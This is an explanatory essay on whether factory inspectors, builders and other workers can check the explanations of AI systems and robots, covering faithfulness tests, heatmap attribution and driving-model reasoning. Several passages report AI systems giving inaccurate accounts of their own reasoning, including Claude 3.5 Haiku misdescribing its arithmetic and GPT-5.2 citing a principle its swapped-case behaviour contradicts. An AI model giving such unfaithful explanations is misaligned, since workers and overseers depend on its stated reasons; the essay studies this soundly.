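# Whether Workers Can Verify the Explanations of the AI Systems and Robots They Work With

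## What can be checked when an AI explains itself to a co-worker

An AI system's explanation is information it gives a person about why it produced an output or took an action. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that builds and tests these explanations. It developed mostly to help engineers debug their own models, but explanations now also reach people who work with a system they didn't help build, including inspectors on a production line, builders near a moving robot, radiologists, and pilots. These workers may want to verify several different things, and a method for verifying one often doesn't help with the others. Two cases, one from a building site and one from a factory, illustrate these differences.

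*Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated building-site scenario to show how a robot could draw its answers from a record of the safety rule that stopped it. A mobile robot with an arm carries a steel beam through a space it shares with a worker and a forklift. The forklift crosses in front of the robot's sensors, the robot's visibility reading drops below a set minimum, and the robot pauses. When the worker asks why, the robot cites the low reading and names the zone it can no longer see. The worker then asks whether guiding the robot past the forklift by hand would help, and the robot answers that it would, as long as the worker stays within a metre of the robot's right side. The researchers did not test the system with builders.

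In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had employees at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, approve or reject printed circuit boards from photographs. The task copied the plant's ordinary inspection job, and workers had 35 minutes for 200 boards, or about ten seconds each. An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Some workers also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the system suspected a defect such as a missing component. They made fewer mistakes than workers who saw only the score.

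### Three checks

The builder may first want to know whether the robot should have stopped. Checking the answer means deciding whether the AI's recommendation or action is correct in the case at hand, and the builder does this by looking to see whether anyone is walking behind the forklift. A pause can be correct even if nobody is there, since the robot had lost sight of the zone. The inspector's task is more clear-cut because the board either has all the right components or doesn't, and at Siemens every worker had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

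Checking an explanation means deciding whether the stated reasons are the ones that drove the output. The robot's reason is believable because the forklift is plainly there, but a person standing too close to the arm would also have stopped the robot, and a badly designed speech module could have produced the sentence about visibility whatever the cause. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the output. Some prefer "fidelity" or, like Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, "correctness". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Workers can judge plausibility on the spot but mostly cannot check faithfulness, and Baer and colleagues take it as given that users in practice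 cannot verify the correctness of the explanations they get.

The remaining check is whether the worker has understood the explanation or the system it describes, which can be tested with questions or tasks. A builder who has understood the robot's reply knows that stepping back will not restart it, because visibility, not distance, triggered the pause. An inspector who has understood the heatmap knows that the coloured patch shows where the system suspects a fault, without identifying what the fault is. Feeling that one has understood is different from understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) added text written by a language model to heatmaps and similar displays. Their 128 participants rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, but those ratings do not show whether anyone understood the displays better.

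Reliance is whether the worker accepts the output or overrides it. Workers over-rely when they accept a wrong output and under-rely when they override a correct one. We can't learn much about comprehension from these mistakes, because an inspector who approves every board with a score above 90 can do fairly well without looking at any heatmaps.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalize part of this in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Let X be a case, such as one board, f(X) its true label, and g(X) the label the model gives it. The model's error z(X) is 1 where f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 where they agree. The person has a private estimate of each of these functions. Checking the answer means estimating z for the board at hand, while a test of comprehension can compare the person's estimate of g with g itself. Explanation methods mostly derive their output from g, and even a perfect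 account of how the model labels boards contains no information about which boards actually work. The person has to supply that knowledge, which Chen and colleagues call intuition. They prove that without assumptions about it, an explanation may improve someone's grasp of g but not of f or z. In this scheme, the explanation is computed from g, so the scheme doesn't cover reasons that a system makes up, and faithfulness has to be checked separately.

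### How one check can pass while another fails

*A faithful account of a wrong decision.* In a variant of the building-site scenario, the visibility reading falls to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.60, and the robot slows down. If dust on a lens caused the low reading and the way ahead is clear, the robot's explanation would be accurate, since the reading did trigger the slowdown, but the slowdown would be needless. The opposite error is dangerous. A faulty sensor could give a high reading and the robot could keep moving towards someone, while a truthful record would show that no safety rule was active. On the circuit board, a speck of dust could lower the score, and a faithful heatmap would mark the speck. Here the explanation helps, because an inspector can recognise dust and approve the board.

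*A right answer with invented reasons.* Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model of the time, added 36 and 59. One computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out its last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, instead of the one it had used. A bookkeeper could quickly confirm the answer and would have no reason to doubt the description.

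This hardly matters for a single sum, but it does when the worker uses the stated reason to predict how the system will do next time. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple defect detector that scores a product photograph by its distance from photographs of faultless products. Heatmaps of its scores mostly highlighted the real defects, but they also highlighted scattered parts of the background. Further analysis traced the background highlights to fine-grained image detail unrelated to defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, which smoothed this detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The heatmap was incomplete rather than invented, but someone who saw a scratch highlighted and concluded that the detector worked by finding scratches would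 have had no warning of that rise. The detector was basic and ran on public test images, though a more sophisticated model in the same study also lost accuracy after the switch.

*Readers can misread a clear explanation.* Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine lay people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants generally understood what an explanation stated, but made mistakes when they wanted information it did not contain. One explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if only one feature changed. Participants judged the feature's importance from characteristics of the curve, without noticing that such a curve does not establish importance. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. The study was small and did not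 involve factory work, but an inspector who assumes that the brightest patch on a heatmap is the most serious fault is reasoning in much the same way.

Trained professionals can misunderstand a machine even when its advice is sound. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, which used to issue the spoken alert "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The alert required pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent, but according to the business-aviation association NBAA (2012), they often increased it. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from Europe's air traffic organisation, lists these unintentional opposite responses among the reasons for a new version, which changed the alert to "Level off, level off". The original alert was an instruction and gave no reasons, so it is not an explanation in the sense used here.

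### Who shares a task with an AI

A person shares a task with an AI system if they act on its output, work beside the machine, or can override it. The circuit-board inspector acts on a score and can overrule it. The builder may never have asked for the robot's help but works beside it. Many factory jobs combine these roles. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot arm at the Silverline factory that photographs kitchen-appliance panels on a working assembly line and shows suspected defects on the operator's screen about half a second later. A human inspector using the software in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) makes the final decision to accept or reject a part, but that authority is of little use if the inspector has no grounds for disagreeing with the software.

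Workers managed by an algorithm are in a different situation, because the system is scoring them. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of factory systems that respond to the state of their workers, discusses a monitor built by Mohapatra and colleagues that estimates fatigue from heart rate and a motion sensor on the chest. Its makers intend the estimates to be used for scheduling work. Someone who loses a shift over a fatigue score is more like a loan applicant than an inspector, and will want to know how to contest the decision. The monitor explains a score by listing the measurements that contributed most to it, a type of explanation called feature attribution. The survey finds that such lists make sense to data scientists but rarely give anyone on the factory floor something to act on, a criticism that applies to inspectors as well as to workers being scored.

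### What people ask

An influential survey of the social-science literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, though it allows that explanations can answer other questions too. Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one decision, as an answer to "Why did you stop?" does, and global if it describes how the whole system works and how well. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), which deals with software that draws up plans, users mostly asked global questions early in development, when they wanted to make sure that the underlying model was right. Local questions came from experts who thought they could improve on a particular plan. The Siemens workers had some information of both kinds. The heatmap was local. The global information was a warning that a score below 90 suggested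 a defect was more likely and that the system could make mistakes. The researchers did not say how often it made them.

Local questions include why-not questions, about what ruled out an alternative ("Why didn't you continue lifting?"), and what-if questions, about what would happen if the situation changed ("What if I step back?"). The robot in the scenario can answer both by testing the alternative against its safety rules, but a heatmap can't answer either. Product designers interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020) reported the same gap in other tools. Users tended to ask for reasons when something surprised them, so they wanted to know why what they expected had not happened. One explanation tool attributed a pair of trousers' poor sales forecast to their boot cut, without indicating whether a skinny cut would have done better.

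Why-questions may matter less to users than the literature assumes. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written descriptions of household robots and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and these had the second-lowest average importance rating of twelve categories. Participants gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle difficulties and make sure it was acting correctly, though these made up just 6.1% of the total. The participants were online volunteers imagining robots at home, but such questions probably matter at least as much on a building site, where the difficulty could be a falling beam.

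### What auditors and developers have that workers lack

People want different things from an AI system depending on their role. Chen and colleagues suggest that decision makers, such as the inspector, mainly want the right label for the case in front of them. Developers look for the model's errors so they can change it. Auditors ask whether the model's behaviour and errors conform to laws and regulations.

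Workers have fewer ways to check an AI system's explanations than developers and researchers do. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) lists what helps in judging a system's explanations: the source code, the training data, and access to the developers and to trusted experts in the field of use. It also describes two ways to find out a system's real reasons: running it on hypothetical scenarios to see whether changing a supposed reason changes the behaviour, and adding probes to the software. Kauffmann and colleagues used roughly the first method to show the weakness of their defect detector. They altered the image processing and counted missed defects against known labels. An inspector with ten seconds per board can do none of this and sees only the score for the unaltered image.

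Workers also rarely learn the outcome. A rejected board typically goes to scrap, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. A defective board that passes inspection may fail months later at a customer's site. The builder who waits for the forklift to pass will never know whether the beam would have hit someone. Without knowing the outcomes, a worker has trouble estimating even roughly how often the system is wrong.

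Unlike an auditor at a desk, the worker can inspect the physical situation. The builder can walk around the forklift and look. The builder can also run a simple test of the what-if answer by standing at the robot's right side and seeing whether it moves off. If it does, that is modest evidence that the explanation matches the robot's actual rules, and better evidence than the presence of a forklift. The inspector can't run a similar test because there is no way to edit the photograph and ask for a new score.

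How far these advantages go depends on several questions that researchers have studied separately. Some concern how systems produce their explanations and whether the explanations match the decisions. Others concern whether seeing an explanation helps a worker catch a wrong answer, how to measure whether a person has understood one, what such tests have found, and whether the findings hold for people working next to a moving robot. The rest concern what technical standards and the law require of an explanation. The answers bear on which of the three checks a worker can carry out.

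## How explanations are produced and whether they match the decision

The robot on the building site reports low visibility because a rule about visibility stopped it, and its software can retrieve that rule. Software that draws a heatmap over a photograph of a circuit board has no such rule, so it has to calculate afterwards which parts of the photograph affected the score. A language model asked for its reasons generates more text by the same process that produced its answer. The method used largely determines how far an explanation can differ from the real cause and what a worker would need in order to notice the difference.

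### Looking the reason up in a record

Xu and colleagues give their robot a safety state, S_t = ⟨H_t, R_t, E_t, P⟩, which it updates at every time step. H_t describes the worker (position, direction of movement, role), R_t the robot (pose, speed, load), and E_t the surroundings, including moving vehicles and anything that blocks the view. P contains the safety limits, such as the minimum distance from a person and the lowest acceptable visibility.

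The planning software proposes an action, such as carrying the beam onwards. Before the robot moves, a safety controller compares the state with the limits and lists every limit the state violates. These are the active constraints, C_t. If there are none, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the controller substitutes a safer action, following a fixed order of priority when several constraints are active. The robot then saves a decision trace, D_t = {S_t, u_t, C_t}, where u_t is the action it took.

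When the forklift cuts visibility to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6, C_t has one entry, "visibility below minimum", and the robot slows down. It answers questions about this as follows:

- *Why did you slow down?* The dialogue software looks in C_t and reports the constraint it finds there.
- *Why didn't you carry on?* The software takes the alternative action, compares it with P, and names the limit that the action would break.
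- *What if the forklift moves?* The software copies the state, changes the relevant entries, and works out the active constraints again. If visibility would rise to, say, 0.75, the list is empty and the robot could carry on.

The limits in P stay fixed throughout, so nobody can talk the robot into accepting 0.52.

The same list of constraints determines both the action and the answer, so the explanation is faithful as long as the software saves what it used. But the trace starts from the sensor readings and doesn't show how the perception software arrived at 0.52. The what-if answers are also partly guesswork, because the robot has to estimate what its sensors would read in a situation that hasn't happened.

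Xu and colleagues' example shows why access to the rules matters. Under their table of rules, the robot should pause when visibility is low, but in the 0.52 case it slows down. An engineer with the trace and the table would spot the mismatch, but a worker told only that visibility was too low would not, because that reason fits either action. Xu and colleagues also give 1.5 metres as an example of the minimum separation, yet the robot offers to let the worker guide it from within one metre. Either a smaller limit applies in that mode or guidance takes priority over distance, and they don't specify which.

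All this comes from a simulated trace of a simple rule-based prototype, with no user study. The trace shows that the method is coherent, but not that it works with noisy sensors or that builders follow the answers.

A builder can see the forklift without help and can test a what-if answer. Someone would need the saved trace to check whether a second constraint was also active, and the list of limits to confirm the 0.6 figure. They would have to inspect the dialogue software to rule out that the sentence about visibility was a stock one.

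The method requires explicit rules, which many robots have. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, a 2025 paper, derives explanations from a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions that a robot steps through. A neural network that scores photographs has no comparable list of conditions to save.

### Estimating which parts of the input mattered

Feature attribution, which the fatigue monitor uses to list the measurements that mattered most, can also score image patches, words, or moments in a sensor recording. Two of the best-known methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both can work without access to the model's internals. They alter the input, see how the output changes, and summarise the changes in a simpler model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues,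 2026) describes this simpler model as one that learns to predict the complex model's behaviour on inputs similar to one case.

An invented circuit board shows the arithmetic. It has an empty socket, which is a real defect, and a harmless smudge. The inspection model gives it a quality score of 20 out of 100. The explanation software edits the photograph and asks for new scores:

| Version of the photograph | Quality score |
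|---|---|
| Original, with empty socket and smudge | 20 |
| Socket filled in, smudge left | 50 |
| Smudge removed, socket left empty | 30 |
| Both repaired | 90 |

Together the two flaws lower the board's score by 70 points, and SHAP divides this loss between them. Emptying the socket on the repaired board lowers the score by 60, from 90 to 30. Emptying it after adding the smudge lowers the score by only 30, from 50 to 20. SHAP averages these two drops, so the socket's share is 45. The drops for the smudge are 40 and 10, so its share is 25, and the two shares add up to 70.

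LIME fits a simple additive formula to the scores, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. With weights of 1 for the original, ½ for each version with one repair, and ¼ for the version with both, the best-fitting formula subtracts 40 points for the socket and 20 for the smudge. It predicts a score of about 17 for the original board, close to the true 20.

The methods give the same order but different amounts. Neither is wrong, because they summarise the same four scores in different ways, but both summaries lose information. Filling in the socket gains 30 points if the smudge is still there and 60 if it isn't, and a single number for the socket can't express both. The problem is worse with real photographs, because an image divided into 20 regions has more than a million possible combinations of repairs, so the software usually tries a sample and estimates the rest.

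The inspector sees only a bright patch over the socket and a dimmer one over the smudge, not these numbers. The patches may be misleading if the software removed a region by painting it grey, because the model may treat a grey square as a missing part. Baer and colleagues note that attribution methods rarely capture all of a model's reasoning and can give conflicting results.

#### Deletion and localization tests

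Researchers mostly measure a heatmap's faithfulness in one of two ways. One is a deletion test, in which they remove regions in order of attributed importance and record how quickly the output changes. If they repair the socket first, the board's score goes from 20 to 50 to 90, whereas if they start with the smudge, it goes from 20 to 30 to 90. The score rises faster when the socket comes first, so a heatmap that ranks the socket higher does better on the test.

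A localization test measures how much of a heatmap falls inside the region containing the relevant feature, or how much of that region the heatmap covers. Researchers therefore need to know in advance where the feature is. Real data rarely include this information, so researchers typically build artificial data in which they control which feature separates the classes.

The same heatmap can score well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose the known region is the socket. A heatmap that marks only the socket gets a perfect localization score, even though it omits the smudge, which accounts for 25 of the 70 lost points. A heatmap that marks both is more faithful to the model but gets a lower localization score because the smudge is outside the known region. Localization measures whether a heatmap marks what the model should have used, and Baer and colleagues cite the criticism that such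 a test is insensitive to the actual model.

Deletion tests examine the actual model, but on altered inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data. Their results depend on how researchers alter the features and can vary between predicted classes. Some researchers therefore retrain the model on the altered data before measuring the change, but they are then measuring a different model from the one that made the decision. Baer and colleagues add that deletion scores mix faithfulness with other properties, such as how compact the explanation is.

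They avoided the problem in their experiment by inventing the data and the classifier. They knew which stretch of each signal determined the answer, so they could draw heatmaps that overlapped with it by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Nobody in a factory knows this, so a claim that a heatmap is "90% faithful" means little without the name of the test.

An inspector can see whether a bright patch covers a visible fault, which helps in checking the answer. This is weak evidence that the explanation matches the decision, because a heatmap method that simply highlighted anything odd-looking would pass the same check. An inspector could run a small deletion test by hand by wiping off the smudge and photographing the board again, but workers in the Siemens experiment had only photographs. A more systematic test requires the ability to submit many altered images, and usually someone with the time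 to do it.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

When a language model explains its own answer, it generates more text from the prompt and the answer, without inspecting the computation that produced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues give this as their first reason for doubting such self-explanations. They also point out that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself, and that models may give coherent but misleading reasons, for instance because they tend to agree with the user.

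Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations are nevertheless informative. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease. Each model gave a yes-or-no style answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted how that model would answer if one or two features of the case were changed. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

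The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of error that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30% (6 of the 20 points of error). Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence against the view that a model's explanations of its own decisions are no more informative than an outsider's.

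Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the related case wrong after reading them. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 7% for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

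The wider results mostly don't suggest a hidden bias, although this example does. When models estimated people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had difficulty describing how they used the most relevant facts. Their test is limited because language models, not people, made the predictions, and because an explanation can help someone predict an answer without describing the steps that led to it.

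Another test asks the model to edit the input so that its own answer would change, then checks whether the answer does change when the model is given the edited version. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much better at this, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Mayne and colleagues found that success also rose with size in both open model families they compared, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but they found no clear trend among commercial models, so greater size may stop helping beyond a certain point.

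Training may also make explanations more faithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a feature-attribution method to construct one-word explanations, then trained models on them. This improved faithfulness, and the improvement carried over to other styles of explanation. The training explanations were estimates, though, so a model trained on them could learn the attribution method's mistakes.

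An office worker can check explanations of this sort more easily than a factory inspector can. If an assistant turns down an application and cites the applicant's short employment, the worker can change that one fact and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason was at most one of several. The worker should also resubmit the original case a few times, because a language model's answer can vary between runs. This tests only one reason in one case. To find out what else influenced the answer, someone would need to run many variants or examine the model's internal computation, as Anthropic did for a model adding 36 and 59.

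### Machines that write their reasons before they move

Some newer robots and cars run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write a few sentences of reasoning, and then produce a movement. The text comes first, so it looks like the cause of the movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish between reasoning that improves performance and reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They define the second kind by what happens when someone changes the text. If "keep lane" is overwritten with "turn right", the car's path should turn right, and nothing else in the model should counteract the change.

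In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on four driving models. They edited each model's written reasoning, fed it back, and measured how far the planned path moved. Any change of wording can affect a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

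In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path by an average of only 3% of the camera effect, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it by 16%. These models seem to need some text in that position but to be little affected by its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, was more sensitive to meaning. Rewriting its decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved the path by 19% of the camera effect.

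Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's stated direction with the direction of its path, without editing anything. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, roughly what a coin toss would give. The measure is crude because it uses the side on which the path ends, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. Even so, the paths that followed "left" and "right" ended only a centimetre apart at the median.

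AutoVLA's text and movements nearly always agreed, yet editing the text hardly changed the movements. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both. A passenger who hears "turning left" and feels the car turn left can therefore tell that the statement matched the movement, but not that the stated reason caused it.

The researchers also took an object that the model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from the camera images. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the text responds to the scene. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed almost the same.

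Foutter and colleagues found a similarly loose link between reasoning and driving when they compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, before and after further training by trial and error. An annotator judged the reasoning in 200 driving samples. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning had not improved or had gotten worse. The researchers then trained a model with a critic that checks whether the reasoning fits the scene and whether each step follows from the last. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% and 18% over two other training methods. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, since a model could write a consistent account while choosing its action in some other way.

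The mismatch can be easier to see with robot arms. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe an arm that correctly planned to pick up a tin of soup and then grasped the cream cheese. In their tests on familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from the movement. To fix this, their system generates several possible movements and simulates the outcome of each, and a second model picks the one that best fits the plan. The written plan then influences what the arm does, because a different plan would lead to a different choice.

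Someone working next to such an arm can catch an error like the cream-cheese one by comparing the announced plan with what the gripper picks up. But the plan only states what the arm will do next. To find out whether a stated reason, such as a blocked path, affected what the arm did, someone would have to edit the text or the camera images and run the model again, which a worker on the floor can't do.

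### Putting a log into words

A language model can also describe a decision it had no part in. The robot acts on its own rules and saves a log, which the language model turns into readable sentences. This is closer to translation than to introspection, and anyone with the log can check the explanation against it.

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of robot explanations in a laboratory copy of an industrial task. A person and a robot arm inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives, and the robot passed on any case it was unsure about. The researchers recorded 18 runs and stored facts about them in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of objects and relations. Software then wrote a comparison of every pair of runs, in stilted but accurate sentences. The most detailed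 comparisons averaged 1,789 words, which a language model cut to 132.

One shortened comparison described a plan as cheaper and faster than another and gave the times and costs of both. It left out that "cost" in this experiment meant how often the robot had been unsure, which is probably what the person at the tray would most want to know.

The researchers judged accuracy by comparing word counts in the long and short versions, leaving out very common words. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure ignores word order, so it would score "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" as identical. A better test would check each statement in the short version against the stored facts, and the log's format makes this possible.

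According to *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, a language model's explanation of a behaviour tree's decision may not match the tree's actual logic, even when the prompt contains the tree and its current state. The paper also cites a user study in which people found such explanations harder to understand and less trustworthy than ones built from fixed templates.

*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) found that a language model invented less in its explanations when it received a compact summary of an agent's behaviour than when it received five raw examples or no record. The comparison covered only 30 explanations, and language models in 2023 were much weaker than today's.

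Readers may not notice invented content in an explanation. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants chose between explanations of an agent's behaviour and were shown what the agent did next so that they could judge accuracy. They liked explanations with invented content about as much as those without. Workers on the floor usually have less information. They can check the visible parts of an account, such as which tray the robot emptied, but need the log to check a stated confidence level or an internal rule.

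### What people ask robots, and when they want an answer

The data a robot needs to save depend on what people will ask it. In Wachowiak and colleagues' survey of household robots, the largest category of questions, at 21%, was about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in a salad. Another 13% were about its abilities, and 11% were about how well the task had gone. A trace like Xu and colleagues' could supply many of the details, but it couldn't answer questions about abilities. For those, Wachowiak and colleagues suggest a fixed list of capabilities or a model that predicts what the robot can do. They warn that a language model may make up an answer if the data are missing.

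Among people new to robots, 23% of questions were about details of the task, compared with 16% among more experienced people, who asked more about how the robot would handle difficulties. Task details made up 36% of questions after a written report but only 16% after a video, where people could see for themselves. A builder working beside a robot is in a position closer to that of someone watching the video, while a supervisor who returns at the end of a shift is more like someone reading the report.

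Although why-questions ranked low, people still considered them worth answering, rating their importance at 3.58 out of 5, against 4.01 for questions about potential problems. People may also want reasons mostly at a few moments, such as when a robot surprises them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described a kitchen robot's unexpected actions to 33 students and academics. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale more than tripled the odds that someone wanted an explanation.

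In one scenario the user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups on the table. The useful explanation is that it can't open the dishwasher door with its hands full. Participants rated explanations that named the decisive circumstances 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness on average. Explanations that named only the action scored 1.5, and those that named only the overall goal scored 1.6. Longer accounts of everything the robot believed scored 3.9.

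Wang and colleagues turned this into a simple procedure. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user expects to come next. It explains any action that isn't on the list, then adds it. It would explain the trip to the dishwasher only once. That could be a drawback on a building site, where a robot may stop in the same way on two days for different reasons and explain only the first stop.

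Research with collaborative factory robots suggests that people working with them prefer brief explanations. *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026), from the Austrian research centre Pro²Future, summarises a study in which people assembled a bicycle with a robot arm. Participants wanted continuous information about the robot's current state and guidance suited to the situation, preferably as short texts and light signals. The centre's earlier account, *Adaptive Explaianability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025), says the researchers provoked uncertainty with delays, wrong parts and ambiguous movements while participants thought aloud. Neither account gives the number of participants. A status light suits this kind of work, but it gives a worker almost no way to check the reason for a robot's action.

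Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, had a cobot explain its errors on request. The robot arm sorted cubes by their printed codes, but the researchers gave some cubes unknown codes and placed others out of reach. The robot first displayed only "Error occurred", and users could then ask what was wrong and why. Five of ten people fixed the error when the dialogue gave short reasons, and eight did when it gave fuller reasons. A difference of three people could easily be chance.

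Both versions also included instructions, such as moving the cube into a marked square, so a user could fix the error without understanding it. But following the instruction let the user test the stated reason. If the robot picks up the cube once it is inside the square, the cube's position was probably the problem.

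## Using an explanation to check the AI's answer

A factory inspector using an AI system mostly needs to know whether a board is faulty. An explanation could help if it made the system's mistakes easier to spot. Most of the evidence doesn't show this benefit, although many researchers expected people who see a bad reason to doubt the answer that comes with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Explanations have clearly helped with a few tasks, including circuit board inspection. Whether they help may depend on how easily a person can check the answer.

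### Doing better than either alone

If accuracy is all that matters, there is little point in adding a person to an AI system that does better alone. Researchers therefore look for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that most earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had not found it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the people, as it was in that study, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often.

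Bansal and colleagues instead chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Participants with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

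On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence figure and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. This was complementary performance, but the explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy on this task or the other two. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so it increased overreliance. The exception was book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided and may have learned to discount its advice.

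The researchers also showed people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then accepted its uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Having a reason to doubt the AI doesn't help people much if they can't work out the right answer themselves.

### When an answer is cheap to check

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on that study, proposed a reason for the failure (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the answer is correct. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

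The paper's main example is a maze. An AI system reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze, which means the AI has saved them no work. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall. They need to solve the maze themselves only if it does.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can help someone who can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who classifies images with 80% accuracy, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Avery can always tell from the AI's explanation whether its answer is right. Avery accepts the right answers and classifies the other 90% of the images unaided, so the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

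Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can be very hard to find but are easy to check. One such problem is to colour the dots of a network with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A network of 20 dots has about 3.5 billion possible colourings, and each extra dot triples the number. But anyone given a finished colouring, called a certificate, can check it by looking at each line once. The path drawn through the maze serves as a certificate in the same way. The analogy is loose, since computers solve ordinary mazes quickly, but people also find it much easier to check a path than to find one.

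A certificate proves only one of the two possible answers. A valid colouring shows that the network can be coloured, but if the AI's colouring is faulty, a valid one may still exist. Similarly, if a path runs through a wall, the AI's argument fails, but another path may exist.

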